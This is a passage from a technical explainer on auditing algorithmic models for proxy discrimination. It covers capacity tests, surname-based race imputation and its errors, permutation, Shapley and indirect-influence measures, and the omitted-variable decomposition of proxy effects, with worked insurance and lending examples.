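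Sharma compared the test with five averages on 10,000 synthetic records with a base rate of 20%. Every feature in the table below except the postcodes has a region where the group's true share is 82.6%. In the "smooth ramp", the share rises steadily with X and reaches that level in the top tenth. The "local pocket" is a tenth of the records, near the middle of the range, and the share outside it is about 13%. The "rare value" occurs in 1% of records.

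| Measure | Two postcodes | Smooth ramp | Local pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest group share (Sharma's test) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Correlation (absolute) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Cramér's V | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Distance correlation | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The local pocket contains about 41% of the whole group, yet its correlation is 0.02 and its AUC is 0.52. The AUC is low partly because Sharma ranked people by X. A decision tree trained to identify the pocket would reach about 0.70, so the low AUC reflects a weakness of ranking by X more than a weakness of classifiers. For the rare value, even the best classifier would stay close to 0.5. All three synthetic scores fall just short of the 0.826 threshold, so the test may miss a feature whose true concentration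 is right at the threshold. When Sharma raised the strength of association from 19 to 40, all three scores exceeded the threshold.

The choice of B remains a judgement. *The Fair Lending Model*, by Black, Bogen and colleagues, drew on 35 interviews about how financial institutions test for discrimination. Sharma quotes its observation that regulators offer "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance", and suggests calculating the Bayes factors of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. The choice of B can decide the result. In Californian census data, people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to the category "some other race". A cautious estimate of the group's share was 29%, just above the 28% threshold that Sharma got by setting B at 3, but far below the threshold of about 72% that B = 19 would have given.

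A feature can also pass the test at B = 19 and still have a large proxy effect. The higher postcode is four times as common in group 1 as in group 0, so its Bayes factor is 4 and its group share of 80% is well below the 95% threshold. Yet in case II, the whole price difference is a proxy effect. The test can find values that nearly identify the group, but passing it does not rule out a proxy effect.

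### Husbands, household workers and false alarms

With B = 19, the test flags the near-perfect matches in the Adult census data, "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flags values that an average would hide, such as private household service, where 94% of the 242 workers are women. The correlation between that occupation and sex is only 0.09, and the AUC is 0.50, because so few people have the job. Mutual information gives a misleading ranking for country of origin. It scores "United States" higher than China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for Asian or Pacific Islander, although people from the United States are less likely than average to belong to that group.

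For very small groups, the test can flag a value even if most people with that value are not in the group. The race category "other" makes up 0.8% of the data, so its threshold is 13.7%. Ecuador exceeds this threshold, although only 27% of the people from Ecuador in these data are recorded as "other". European courts would be unlikely to see an inextricable link in this case. The threshold for white people, by contrast, is 99.1%, and no value reaches it.

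Taking a maximum also produces false alarms. Suppose postcode is unrelated to membership in a group that makes up 20% of the population, and the data contain a thousand postcodes with five people in each. The chance that all five people in a given postcode belong to the group is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The chance that this happens in at least one of the thousand postcodes is about 27%, and the highest share would then be 100%. The more regions an analyst checks, and the smaller they are, the more often chance alone will trigger the test.

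Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower bound on each share instead of the share itself. For five out of five, the bound is about 0.7, which removes the false alarm at B = 19. In the census data, Sharma also left out values with fewer than 30 records, which excluded Laos and Cambodia. The bound accounts for chance in one region at a time but not for the number of regions, so an analyst who tests many features against many groups needs a further correction. A simple safeguard is to find the most revealing region in one half of the data and measure its share in the other half.

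### Features in combination

An analyst who applies any of the measures so far to one feature at a time can miss features that reveal the protected attribute only in combination. For example, suppose two yes-or-no features are each split evenly within both groups, but their values always differ for people in group 1 and always match for people in group 0. Neither feature alone reveals anything about the group, but together they reveal it with certainty. Weerts and colleagues give location data as a practical case. Coordinates that place a phone in a women's bathroom or at a place of worship reveal sex or religion, but latitude or longitude alone would not.

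Many weak signals can also reveal the group when combined. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 answer yes to a question. The correlation with the group is 0.2, and guessing from that answer is right 60% of the time. If the answers are independent within each group, a majority vote over 25 such questions is right about 85% of the time, and over 101 questions about 98% of the time. A long record of online activity can reveal someone's group in this way, as *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warned.

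A joint test trains a classifier to predict A from all the features on one part of the data and scores it on the rest. Weerts and colleagues advise using the same type of model as the one that will make the decisions, so that the test can find any pattern that model could use. To see what one feature contributes, the analyst can train the classifier again without it and compare the scores. If two features carry the same information, removing either one barely changes the score, even when each reveals a lot about A, so the analyst should also report the score for the feature alone. The joint test does not measure influence, which is whether a deployed model actually uses a combination of features that predicts A.

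Ceccon and colleagues ran this joint test on seven data sets. In the Adult data, a classifier predicted sex from the other features with an AUC of 0.93 and marital status with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC for race was only 0.69 in COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, and 0.68 in a census data set on employment.

They then simulated biased records by changing favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, and trained models on the altered data. When they changed all of these outcomes, the gap between men and women in how often the model identified truly favourable cases grew from 0.08 to 0.55 in the Adult data. In the employment data, where the features reveal less about race, the gap grew only from 0.05 to 0.09. Removing the most revealing features one by one weakened the effect of the altered records. So high joint capacity made it easier for a model to reproduce bias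 in the outcomes, though the data sets also differ in other ways.

Adding features does not always make a protected attribute much easier to predict. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) studied the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported their race. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict race from information in names and addresses. Then they added more than 1,000 other features, including age, insurance, allergies, procedures, and diagnoses chosen partly for their association with race. On a score that reaches 1 if the classifier finds every member of each group without false positives, the model improved only from 0.933 to 0.944. With all groups weighted equally, it improved from 0.585 to 0.621.

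Cheng and colleagues conclude that the usual argument about weak signals relies too heavily on the signals being independent. Medical features overlap with one another and with what names and addresses already reveal. This result is good evidence against assuming that a large data set must encode race almost perfectly, but it comes from one field, and most lenders do not put names into a credit model. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit variables predicted race better than zip codes did. A lender therefore needs to run the joint test on its own features. It also needs to check each group separately, because accuracy can differ widely between groups. Cheng and colleagues' model identified 72% of Asian patients from names and addresses, but only 7% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

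### When nobody recorded the attribute

All these measures require data on the protected attribute, which many organisations do not have. American lenders must record race for mortgages but generally may not ask for it on other loans, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Analysts then usually work with an imputed attribute, a probability of belonging to each group estimated from other data. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

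P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σᵣ′ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r. The Census Bureau publishes these shares for common surnames. P(g | r) is the proportion of the whole group that lives in area g. A later version, BIFSG, also multiplies by P(f | r), the proportion of the group with first name f.

In the tables Cheng and colleagues used, 23.1% of people called Smith are Black and 70.9% are white. Suppose a Smith lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 0.5 of every 100,000 white Americans. If we ignore the other groups, the weights are 0.231 × 3 = 0.693 for Black and 0.709 × 0.5 = 0.355 for white, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.693/1.048, or 66%. If the person's first name is Michael, the name of 1.5% of Black people and 2.7% of white people in those tables, the probability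 falls to 52%.

The multiplication is valid only if names and addresses are independent within each group. They often are not, for example where relatives with the same surname live near one another. The name tables also cover only about 90% of voters' surnames, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), which proposes predicting the racial make-up of unlisted surnames from similar listed ones. Cheng and colleagues note that the missing names are disproportionately common among minorities.

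Marriage causes another error, because a woman who takes her husband's surname is then classified using the racial makeup of people with that surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked BIFSG against the self-reported race of voters in six southern states. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women. North Carolina's voter files also include earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women there who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who had the same new surname, using the current surname gave the correct race for 10.9%, while using the earlier one gave the correct race for 50.6%.

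### How imputation errors change the measurements

For most features, errors in the imputed attribute make capacity look smaller than it is. Let μ₁ be the average imputed probability among true members of the group and μ₀ the average among non-members. If the errors are unrelated to the feature X, a region whose true group share is p will appear to have a share of

pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀.

Sharma gives an example with μ₁ = 0.9, μ₀ = 0.1 and a base rate of 50%. A region with a true share of 95% appears to have a share of 86%, so the test at B = 19 misses it. Sharma corrects this by putting the threshold through the same formula, which lowers it from 95% to 86%. Estimating μ₁ and μ₀ requires a sample of people whose group is known.

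This correction fails when the feature is an input to the imputation. Suppose an analyst imputes group membership from the two postcodes alone, giving everyone in postcode 1 a probability of 0.8 and everyone in postcode 0 a probability of 0.2. Postcode then completely determines the imputed attribute, so their correlation is 1 instead of 0.6. The average probability in each postcode is correct only because the analyst assigned it. Here μ₁ is 0.68 and μ₀ is 0.32, so Sharma's formula would lower a threshold of 80% to 61%, although the imputation had not reduced the apparent shares. The same circularity affects a joint test that includes addresses or names, because the classifier can relearn the imputation formula. To measure how much a postcode reveals about group membership, an analyst needs recorded group membership or census figures for the area.

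Imputing group membership also distorts the group gap, and the direction depends on how the analyst uses the membership probabilities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group a and 30 from group b, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group a and 30% for group b, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely group labels the whole rich neighbourhood a and the whole poor one b, and finds a gap of 100 points. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40 points.

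More data would not fix the first method. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that its estimate converges on the average outcome of the people the analyst assigned to a group, not the average outcome of the group's actual members. Fractional counting is exact here only because neighbours receive the same treatment. Fractional counting understates the gap if members of group a do better than their neighbours in group b.

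Chen and colleagues found both errors when they estimated applicants' race from census tract in about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and compared the results with the applicants' known race. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps in approval, and fractional counting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign someone to a group from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the proportion of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The choice of method has mattered in practice, since BISG estimates supported a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company.

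Errors in an imputed group also carry over into regressions that use it as an input. Xin and colleagues show that each estimated group effect becomes a mixture of the true effects. Suppose Black customers pay 50 more than white customers, 20% of the people labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black. The estimated difference is 0.8 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 37.5. That calculation assumes the labelling errors are otherwise unrelated to prices. In Xin and colleagues' data on car insurance in North Carolina, the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and the estimated differences could be too large or too small.

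One correction, called BIRDiE, uses surnames as information about race and assumes that surname and outcome are otherwise unrelated among people of the same race in the same place with the same other recorded characteristics. Married names can violate this assumption, because women who marry outside their racial group may differ from other women in it. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the gap in party preference between Asian men and women. Using women's earlier surnames, or leaving out the surname when a woman shares it with her partner, removed much of the bias. However, leaving it out makes it harder to classify individuals accurately, because most married women have a husband of the same race.

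An analyst who does not trust such an assumption can report a range instead. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and colleagues showing that imputed probabilities generally do not determine the gap, but that an analyst can calculate the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the data. Suppose a neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and the lender approves 73 of the 100. The lender may have approved all 30 applicants from group b, or only 3 if it approved everyone in group a, so group b's approval rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Narrowing that range requires either an assumption about how the lender treats neighbours from different groups or better data, such as a sample of applicants who have stated their own race.

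## Measuring how much a feature moves the output

To measure the influence of a feature X, such as postcode, an analyst changes X in a person's record, reruns the model with the other inputs unchanged, and records how far the output moves. This changes only the model's input, not where the person lives.

In a linear score, raising a feature by one unit changes the output by the feature's weight, such as the 2 for recent loan applications in the invented credit score. In other models, the change depends on the person and on the old and new values. For example, a model might penalise only people who have short credit histories and more than five loan applications. The analyst therefore has to choose which values to try, which people to try them on, and what to compare afterwards.

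### Shuffling a column

The simplest method is permutation, which Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trace to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. The analyst shuffles the column of values for X, so that each person receives a value at random from the data, and runs the existing model on the altered records. Breiman's measure of importance is the increase in error:

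VI(X) = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with X shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ],

where f is the model, yᵢ is what actually happened to person i, and L is a measure of error such as the squared difference.

In case II of the two-postcode example, shuffling gives half the customers the other postcode, which changes their price by 30. The mean squared change in price is therefore ½ × 30² = 450. The mean squared error also rises by 450, because each price equals the average loss in its postcode.

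The change in output and the change in error can differ. If a model gives weight to a feature that is pure noise, shuffling that feature changes people's scores but leaves the average error on new data the same. For a proxy audit, the change in output is usually more relevant, since a score affects people whether or not it is accurate. Measuring it also doesn't require data on outcomes.

### Quantitative Input Influence

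Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, turned this idea into a family of measures. The analyst picks a quantity of interest Q and calculates

ι(X) = Q(actual inputs) − Q(inputs with X replaced by a random draw).

The random draw comes from the values of X in the whole population, regardless of the person's other inputs. Q can be one person's chance of approval, a group's approval rate, or the difference in approval rates between groups.

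Their example is a moving company whose hiring system receives applicants' gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated with each other and with being hired. The system accepts 20% of women. Replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value does not change this rate, but doing the same with her lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that the system relies on lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend legally as a business necessity.

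Datta, Sen and Zick also trained models to predict income from the Adult census data, with and without sex as an input. In a logistic regression, the correlation between sex and the prediction was 0.218 with sex as an input and 0.215 without it. Removing sex reduced its influence from 0.036 to zero, because a model's output cannot depend on an input it does not receive. Measuring the influence of the protected attribute therefore cannot reveal whether a model uses proxies for it, so the analyst has to measure the influence of the other inputs.

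Using the gap between groups as Q shows which inputs widen it. In the income model, scrambling marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by about 9 percentage points, while scrambling sex itself narrowed it by about 7. Scrambling people's relationship to the householder widened the gap by about 9 points, even though the values "husband" and "wife" identify sex almost perfectly. In a model that predicted arrests among young Americans, scrambling drug history widened the racial gap, so the model's use of drug history had made the gap smaller, even though drug history was correlated with race.

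### Shapley values

Changing one input at a time can miss influence that depends on a combination. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing either age or income alone makes no difference. In the Adult data, Datta, Sen and Zick found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the result.

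Shapley values address this by changing inputs in sets. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when the inputs in set S keep this person's values and the others are random, minus the model's average output. The Shapley value of X is

φ(X) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {X}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S that leaves out X. In words, the analyst fixes the inputs at the person's values one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes when X is fixed, and averages over all possible orders.

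Suppose half of the population is old, half is rich, and the two are independent. The model then approves a quarter of people. For someone young and poor, fixing age first lowers the chance of approval from ¼ to 0, and fixing income afterwards changes nothing. If income is fixed first, it causes the whole drop instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of −⅛, and the two values sum to −¼, the difference between this person's result and the average.

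Shapley values always add up in this way, and they give equal credit to inputs that have the same effect in every combination. Datta, Sen and Zick cite a proof that they are the only measure that has both properties and also gives an input more credit whenever its contributions grow. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so in practice software estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

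One study used Shapley values to explain an income model's prediction for a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with capital gains of $14,344. The model classified him as low-income, although only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 are. The inputs that counted most against him were marital status, relationship to the householder and education, rather than ethnicity or country of origin, which he might have suspected.

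### The problem of correlated inputs

To calculate a Shapley value, the analyst needs values for the inputs outside S. The marginal version draws them from the whole population, as Datta, Sen and Zick do. The conditional version draws them only from people who share this person's values on the inputs in S, which preserves the correlations between inputs. When inputs are correlated, the two versions can give different Shapley values.

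*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs always have the same value, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the marginal version gives the first input a Shapley value of ½ and the second a value of 0. The conditional version gives each input ¼, crediting the second even though the model never uses it, because the second input reveals the value of the first.

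The same thing happens with the two postcodes if the analyst lists the customer's group as an input, even though the price doesn't depend on it. In case I, a member of group 1 who lives in postcode 1 pays 150, which is 25 more than the average customer. The marginal version attributes all 25 to the postcode. In the conditional version, learning the group first raises the expected price by 15, because members of group 1 pay 140 on average. Learning the group after the postcode adds nothing, so the group's Shapley value is 7.5 and the postcode's is 17.5.

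The conditional version picks up any association between the group and the price, whatever its cause, so its result can't be read as the amount of proxying. It gives the group 7.5 in case I, which involves no proxying, and 4.5 in case II, where the postcode acts only as a proxy.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version by distinguishing a person's real features from the values entered into the algorithm. Real postcodes are correlated with other real features, but an analyst can enter any postcode and leave the other inputs unchanged. In causal inference, this is called an intervention, and the marginal version calculates its result. The creators of SHAP, the software package that popularised Shapley values for explaining models, had defined the values with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues warn against "improving" the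 package with better estimates of the conditional averages.

### Pregnant men

The marginal version has a different problem, which is that it tests the model on combinations of features that are rare or impossible in real data. Suppose 95% of the people in postcode 1 rent their homes and 95% of those in postcode 0 own theirs. After an analyst shuffles the postcodes, half of the records pair a postcode with the type of housing that is less common there, compared with 5% of real customers. Hooker and Mentch give a more extreme example. If a model receives both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status would test it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

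A model's outputs for combinations of features that are rare or absent in its training data depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known weights. Five of the features had a weight of 1. Two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the other three were independent. Shuffling should have ranked all five equally. In random forests and neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. In linear models, it ranked the features correctly, because a linear model extrapolates along a straight line.

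In another simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features, but shuffling the irrelevant one still changed the random forest's predictions. Shuffling paired high values of one feature with low values of the other, a combination absent from the training data, and for those inputs the forest's trees relied on either feature. The forest does use the irrelevant feature there, as Janzing and colleagues would presumably point out, but that use affects nobody if no applicant ever has such a combination. A developer could also exploit these unrealistic queries to mislead an auditor.

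Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the new value of X from its distribution among people with similar other inputs, or training a second model without X or with X shuffled. The drawback is that importance "requires at least one more model", as the subtitle of their journal article puts it (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*). The choice of method can change the result considerably. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it, but as quite unimportant when they also retrained the model.

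*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds extrapolation errors in all non-trivial importance measures that shuffle features without restriction. It proposes three alternatives that reduce or eliminate these errors. One uses a restricted form of accumulated local effects plots, which add up the effects of small changes to a feature.

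Retraining suits a developer who wants to know whether a model can perform well without a feature, but is less suitable for a proxy audit because the retrained model is not the one that makes the decisions. If two features carry the same information, removing either one makes little difference because the new model relies on the other. An auditor who removed postcode and school district one at a time could conclude that neither mattered, even though the deployed model relied on both. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing such features together.

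For a model already in use, replacing a feature's value with values drawn from similar people and rerunning the existing model avoids both problems. A feature the model never uses scores zero, since changing it cannot change the output, and the altered records remain realistic. But if the other inputs almost determine the postcode, there are few realistic alternatives, and the postcode's measured influence will be small even if the model gives it a large weight. The analyst should then report the combined influence of the correlated inputs.

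### What a Shapley value does not say about a person

Even with independent inputs, a Shapley value is easy to misread. It measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between a person's output and the average output, not how the output would change if the feature changed. Suppose a score depends only on age and rises steadily from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. Someone who scores 50 has a Shapley value of zero for age, even though being a year older would raise their score.

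*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can be no better than random guessing for deciding whether the output near a given person rises, falls or stays the same when a feature changes. This holds if the model could be any reasonably complex neural network. It can happen because the scores also depend on what the model does for people far from that person. The result applies to any method whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which scores each feature as if it were alone when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

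Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. An auditor who concludes that postcode has no effect on a model's output because its Shapley value is near zero makes the same mistake.

The theorem is about the worst case over a large class of models, so it doesn't show that Shapley values usually mislead. It also doesn't cover linear models, where a marginal Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average, so an analyst can recover the weight. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard data sets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such scores can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs include one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups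 of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For a postcode, this means replacing it with several realistic alternatives for each of many real applicants, then reporting the distribution of the changes in output, since an average alone could hide a large effect on a few people.

### Removing every trace of the attribute

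The methods so far start with a feature and follow its effect on the output. Adler, Falk and colleagues (*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, 2016) start with the protected attribute and measure how much the model depends on information about that attribute in any of its inputs. Their example is redlining, in which lenders used zip codes in place of race.

Their method changes the other inputs until they no longer reveal the attribute. For a numerical input such as income, the analyst finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces their income with the median, across groups, of the incomes at that rank. If people at the 30th percentile earn 20,000 in one group and 30,000 in the other, both receive 25,000. The order within each group stays the same, but the two groups now have the same distribution of incomes. The analyst does this for every input, runs the existing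 model on the new records, and calculates

indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data.

Adler and colleagues tested this on 6,000 synthetic records with three inputs that contained the same information: the row number, twice the row number, and its negative. A decision tree used only the row number and classified every record correctly. In an audit of direct influence, only the row number mattered. Removing the information in any one of the three inputs from the others reduced accuracy to between 50% and 53%, about the same as guessing.

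In the Adult data, scrambling the sex column left almost all of another decision tree's classifications unchanged, but also removing information about sex from the other inputs changed 13% of them. Doing the same for race changed 8%. The method alters one input at a time, so it can leave in information that only a combination of inputs reveals.

Indirect influence also differs from the proxy effect. For the three insurers, removing information about the group means reassigning postcodes until each group is split evenly between the two postcodes, which gives 30% of customers the wrong postcode. In case I, these customers' prices are wrong by 50, so the mean squared error rises by 0.3 × 50² = 750. In case II, it rises by 450. Measured indirect influence is higher in case I, where there is no proxying, because removing information about the group also removes accurate information about the place.

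### Capacity and influence in the same computation

A feature can have both capacity and influence without the model using the part of it that reveals the group. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, imagine a bank with customers in four zip codes, two mainly white and two mainly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white zip codes, it uses zip code as a proxy for race. If it lends only in one white and one Black zip code, it still uses a feature that reveals race, but its choice of zip codes is unrelated to race.

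A bank can also hide its use of race. Suppose half of the applicants of each race are keen to borrow. The bank could approve the keen applicants from white zip codes and, from Black zip codes, the reluctant ones, who are less likely to take the loan. Approval would then be uncorrelated with race, even though the bank used racially distinct zip codes to decide whom to approve.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore look for proxies in the steps of the model's calculation. They treat the model as a program and split it into an intermediate computation P and the rest of the program. The model has proxy use of A if it contains some P that meets two conditions. The association between P and A must be at least ε, where

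association = 1 − [ H(P | A) + H(A | P) ] / H(P, A),

and H measures uncertainty. The influence of P must be at least δ, where influence is the probability that the decision changes when P takes the value it has for a randomly chosen other person. Both run from 0 to 1, and the analyst chooses the thresholds ε and δ.

The association is high only if P predicts A and A predicts P. A one-way test would flag most models that have many inputs. Exact zip code, for example, predicts race but is not predictable from it. Whether someone lives in a mostly white zip code predicts race and is predictable from it, so it has a high association.

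An analyst has to see inside the model to apply this definition. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no definition based only on how inputs map to outputs can satisfy four properties that seem reasonable, such as finding no proxy use when the inputs are independent of the attribute. Their own definition depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts. A developer could evade the test by rewriting the program so that no single step predicts race.

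Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues applied the method to the promotion rules in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters in New Haven. The whole procedure had an association of 0.044 with race, while the rules for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. A model trained on Japanese credit applications, with gender left out of the data, had an association of 0.005 with gender, but its first step, which checked whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. A lender could probably justify that step as relevant to repayment. They call a proxy use discrimination only if a person judges it inappropriate.

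### Proxies in linear models

A linear model has no natural sequence of steps, since its terms give the same sum in any order. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore consider every part of the sum. If the model is β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1.

A component can include all, some or none of each term. It counts as a proxy if

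Cov(P, A)² / (Var(P) Var(A)) ≥ ε and Var(P) / Var(output) ≥ δ.

The association is the squared correlation between P and A. The influence is based on the same experiment as before, in which P is replaced with its value for a random other person. The mean squared change in the output is 2 × Var(P). Yeom and colleagues define influence as Var(P) divided by the variance of the output, so the whole model has an influence of 1.

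Checking the inputs separately would miss some of these proxies. Suppose X₂ has the same variance as A but is unrelated to it, and X₁ = A − X₂. The association of X₂ with A is 0. X₁ has twice the variance of A, so its association with A is ½. But X₁ + X₂ = A, so a model that adds the two inputs reproduces the protected attribute exactly, with an association of 1.

Yeom and colleagues search the infinitely many components by solving an optimisation problem that finds the one with the greatest influence among those whose association is at least ε. An approximate version takes less than a second. If it finds no proxy, there is none, but it can overestimate influence and so raise false alarms.

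#### Chicago's list and the crime data

They first examined Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a model the city's police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. They kept the 290,085 people who had complete records and were listed as Black or white and as male or female. They did not have the model itself, so they fitted a linear regression to its scores using the same eight inputs. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in the scores.

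The proxies for race were weak. Among components with an association of at least 0.02, the greatest influence was 0.23. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, it was below 0.01. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either association or influence much above 0.05, and with both at 0.05 the regression contains no proxy for race. This is reasonable evidence about the regression, but the city's own model could contain a proxy in the 20% of variation that the regression did not capture.

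The second test used census and crime data on 1,994 American communities. After removing direct measures of race and columns with missing values, Yeom and colleagues trained a regression to predict violent crime from the remaining 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions.

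One proxy combined 58 of the inputs and had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The highest association of any single input was 0.73, so a review of individual columns would have underestimated how closely part of the model tracked race. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. It varied 14.5 times as much as the output, which is possible because other terms cancel most of that variation.

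It is debatable whether a component that the rest of the model cancels should count as a proxy. When inputs are nearly identical, a regression can give one a large positive weight and another a large negative weight with little effect on anyone's score. An influence of 14.5 may therefore reflect how the regression divided weight among similar inputs more than how the model treats different communities.

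#### Exempt variables

Some features may be legitimate to use even though they reveal the group. Yeom and colleagues let the analyst name one such feature as exempt. They excuse a proxy P if it stops being a proxy without the exempt feature, and if its association with A exceeds that of the exempt feature by less than a tolerance ε′. The second condition limits how much association other features can add. If X₁ were exempt in the example above, removing it would leave only X₂, which is not a proxy, so the first condition is met. But the sum has an association of 1, compared with ½ for X₁, so the analyst would excuse the sum only if ε′ were greater than ½.

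In the Chicago model, gang membership was more strongly associated with race than any other input was. Yeom and colleagues exempted it because it plausibly causes involvement in violence. Every remaining proxy had an association below 0.033, so much of the model's proxy use came from this one input. Whether the police should be allowed to use it is a separate question that depends partly on how accurately they record gang membership. In the crime data, exempting any one input made little difference, because the others could replace it.

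### The same scores for different insurers

A feature's association and influence are not enough to determine how much of its effect is a proxy effect. Each of the three insurers uses postcode as its only input, so postcode accounts for all the variation in price and has an influence of 1 on the scale for linear models. Its association with the group is 0.6² = 0.36 in every case. The other measures differ between the insurers but rank the insurers in the wrong order.

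| | Case I | Case II | Case III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Influence (Yeom and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared change in price after shuffling postcodes | 1,250 | 450 | 882 |
| Conditional Shapley value of the group, for a member of group 1 in postcode 1 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Increase in squared error after removing information about the group | 750 | 450 | 630 |
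| Proxy effect | 0 | 30 | 12 |

Exempting the postcode would excuse all three insurers, including the one in case II, whose postcodes predict losses only because they reveal the group. To decide whether the exemption is justified, the analyst needs to know whether the postcode still predicts losses among customers of the same group.

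## Testing whether a feature predicts only because it stands in for the attribute

Re-estimation tests whether postcode still predicts losses among customers of the same group. An analyst fits the model once without the protected attribute and once with it, then compares postcode's weights in the two models. If postcode predicts losses only because it reveals the group, its weight falls to zero in the second model. If the group makes no difference to losses, the weight stays the same.

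### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose an outcome Y, such as the loss on an insurance policy, depends on a feature and a protected attribute:

Y = α + βX + γA + error.

Here β is how much Y rises with each unit of X among people of the same group, and γ is the difference between the groups among people with the same X. A model without A can still use whatever X reveals about A. The best straight-line prediction of A from X is

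A = d + δX + error,

where δ is the slope of A on X. Putting the second equation into the first gives

Y = (α + γd) + (β + γδ)X + error.

The weight on X in the attribute-blind model is therefore β + γδ. The first term is the direct effect and the second is the proxy effect. In case III of the two-postcode example, β is 30, γ is 20 and δ is 0.6, so the weight is 30 + 20 × 0.6 = 42. When the insurer adds the group to the model, the weight falls to 30. The drop of 12 is the proxy effect.

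Adding the group can also raise the weight. In the example where postcode's direct and proxy effects cancel out, the weight rises from 0 to 30. An analyst who looks only for weights that shrink would miss this.

If the model has other inputs, δ is the slope of A on X with those inputs held fixed, so a feature's proxy effect depends on what else is in the model. Suppose the insurer in case III also uses the language in which customers write to it as an input. Language has no effect on losses but helps predict the group, and among customers who use the same language, δ is only 0.2. The weight on postcode becomes 30 + 20 × 0.2 = 34. Postcode's proxy effect falls from 12 to 4, but only because the weight on language now captures part of the group's effect, so the analyst needs to compare all the weights.

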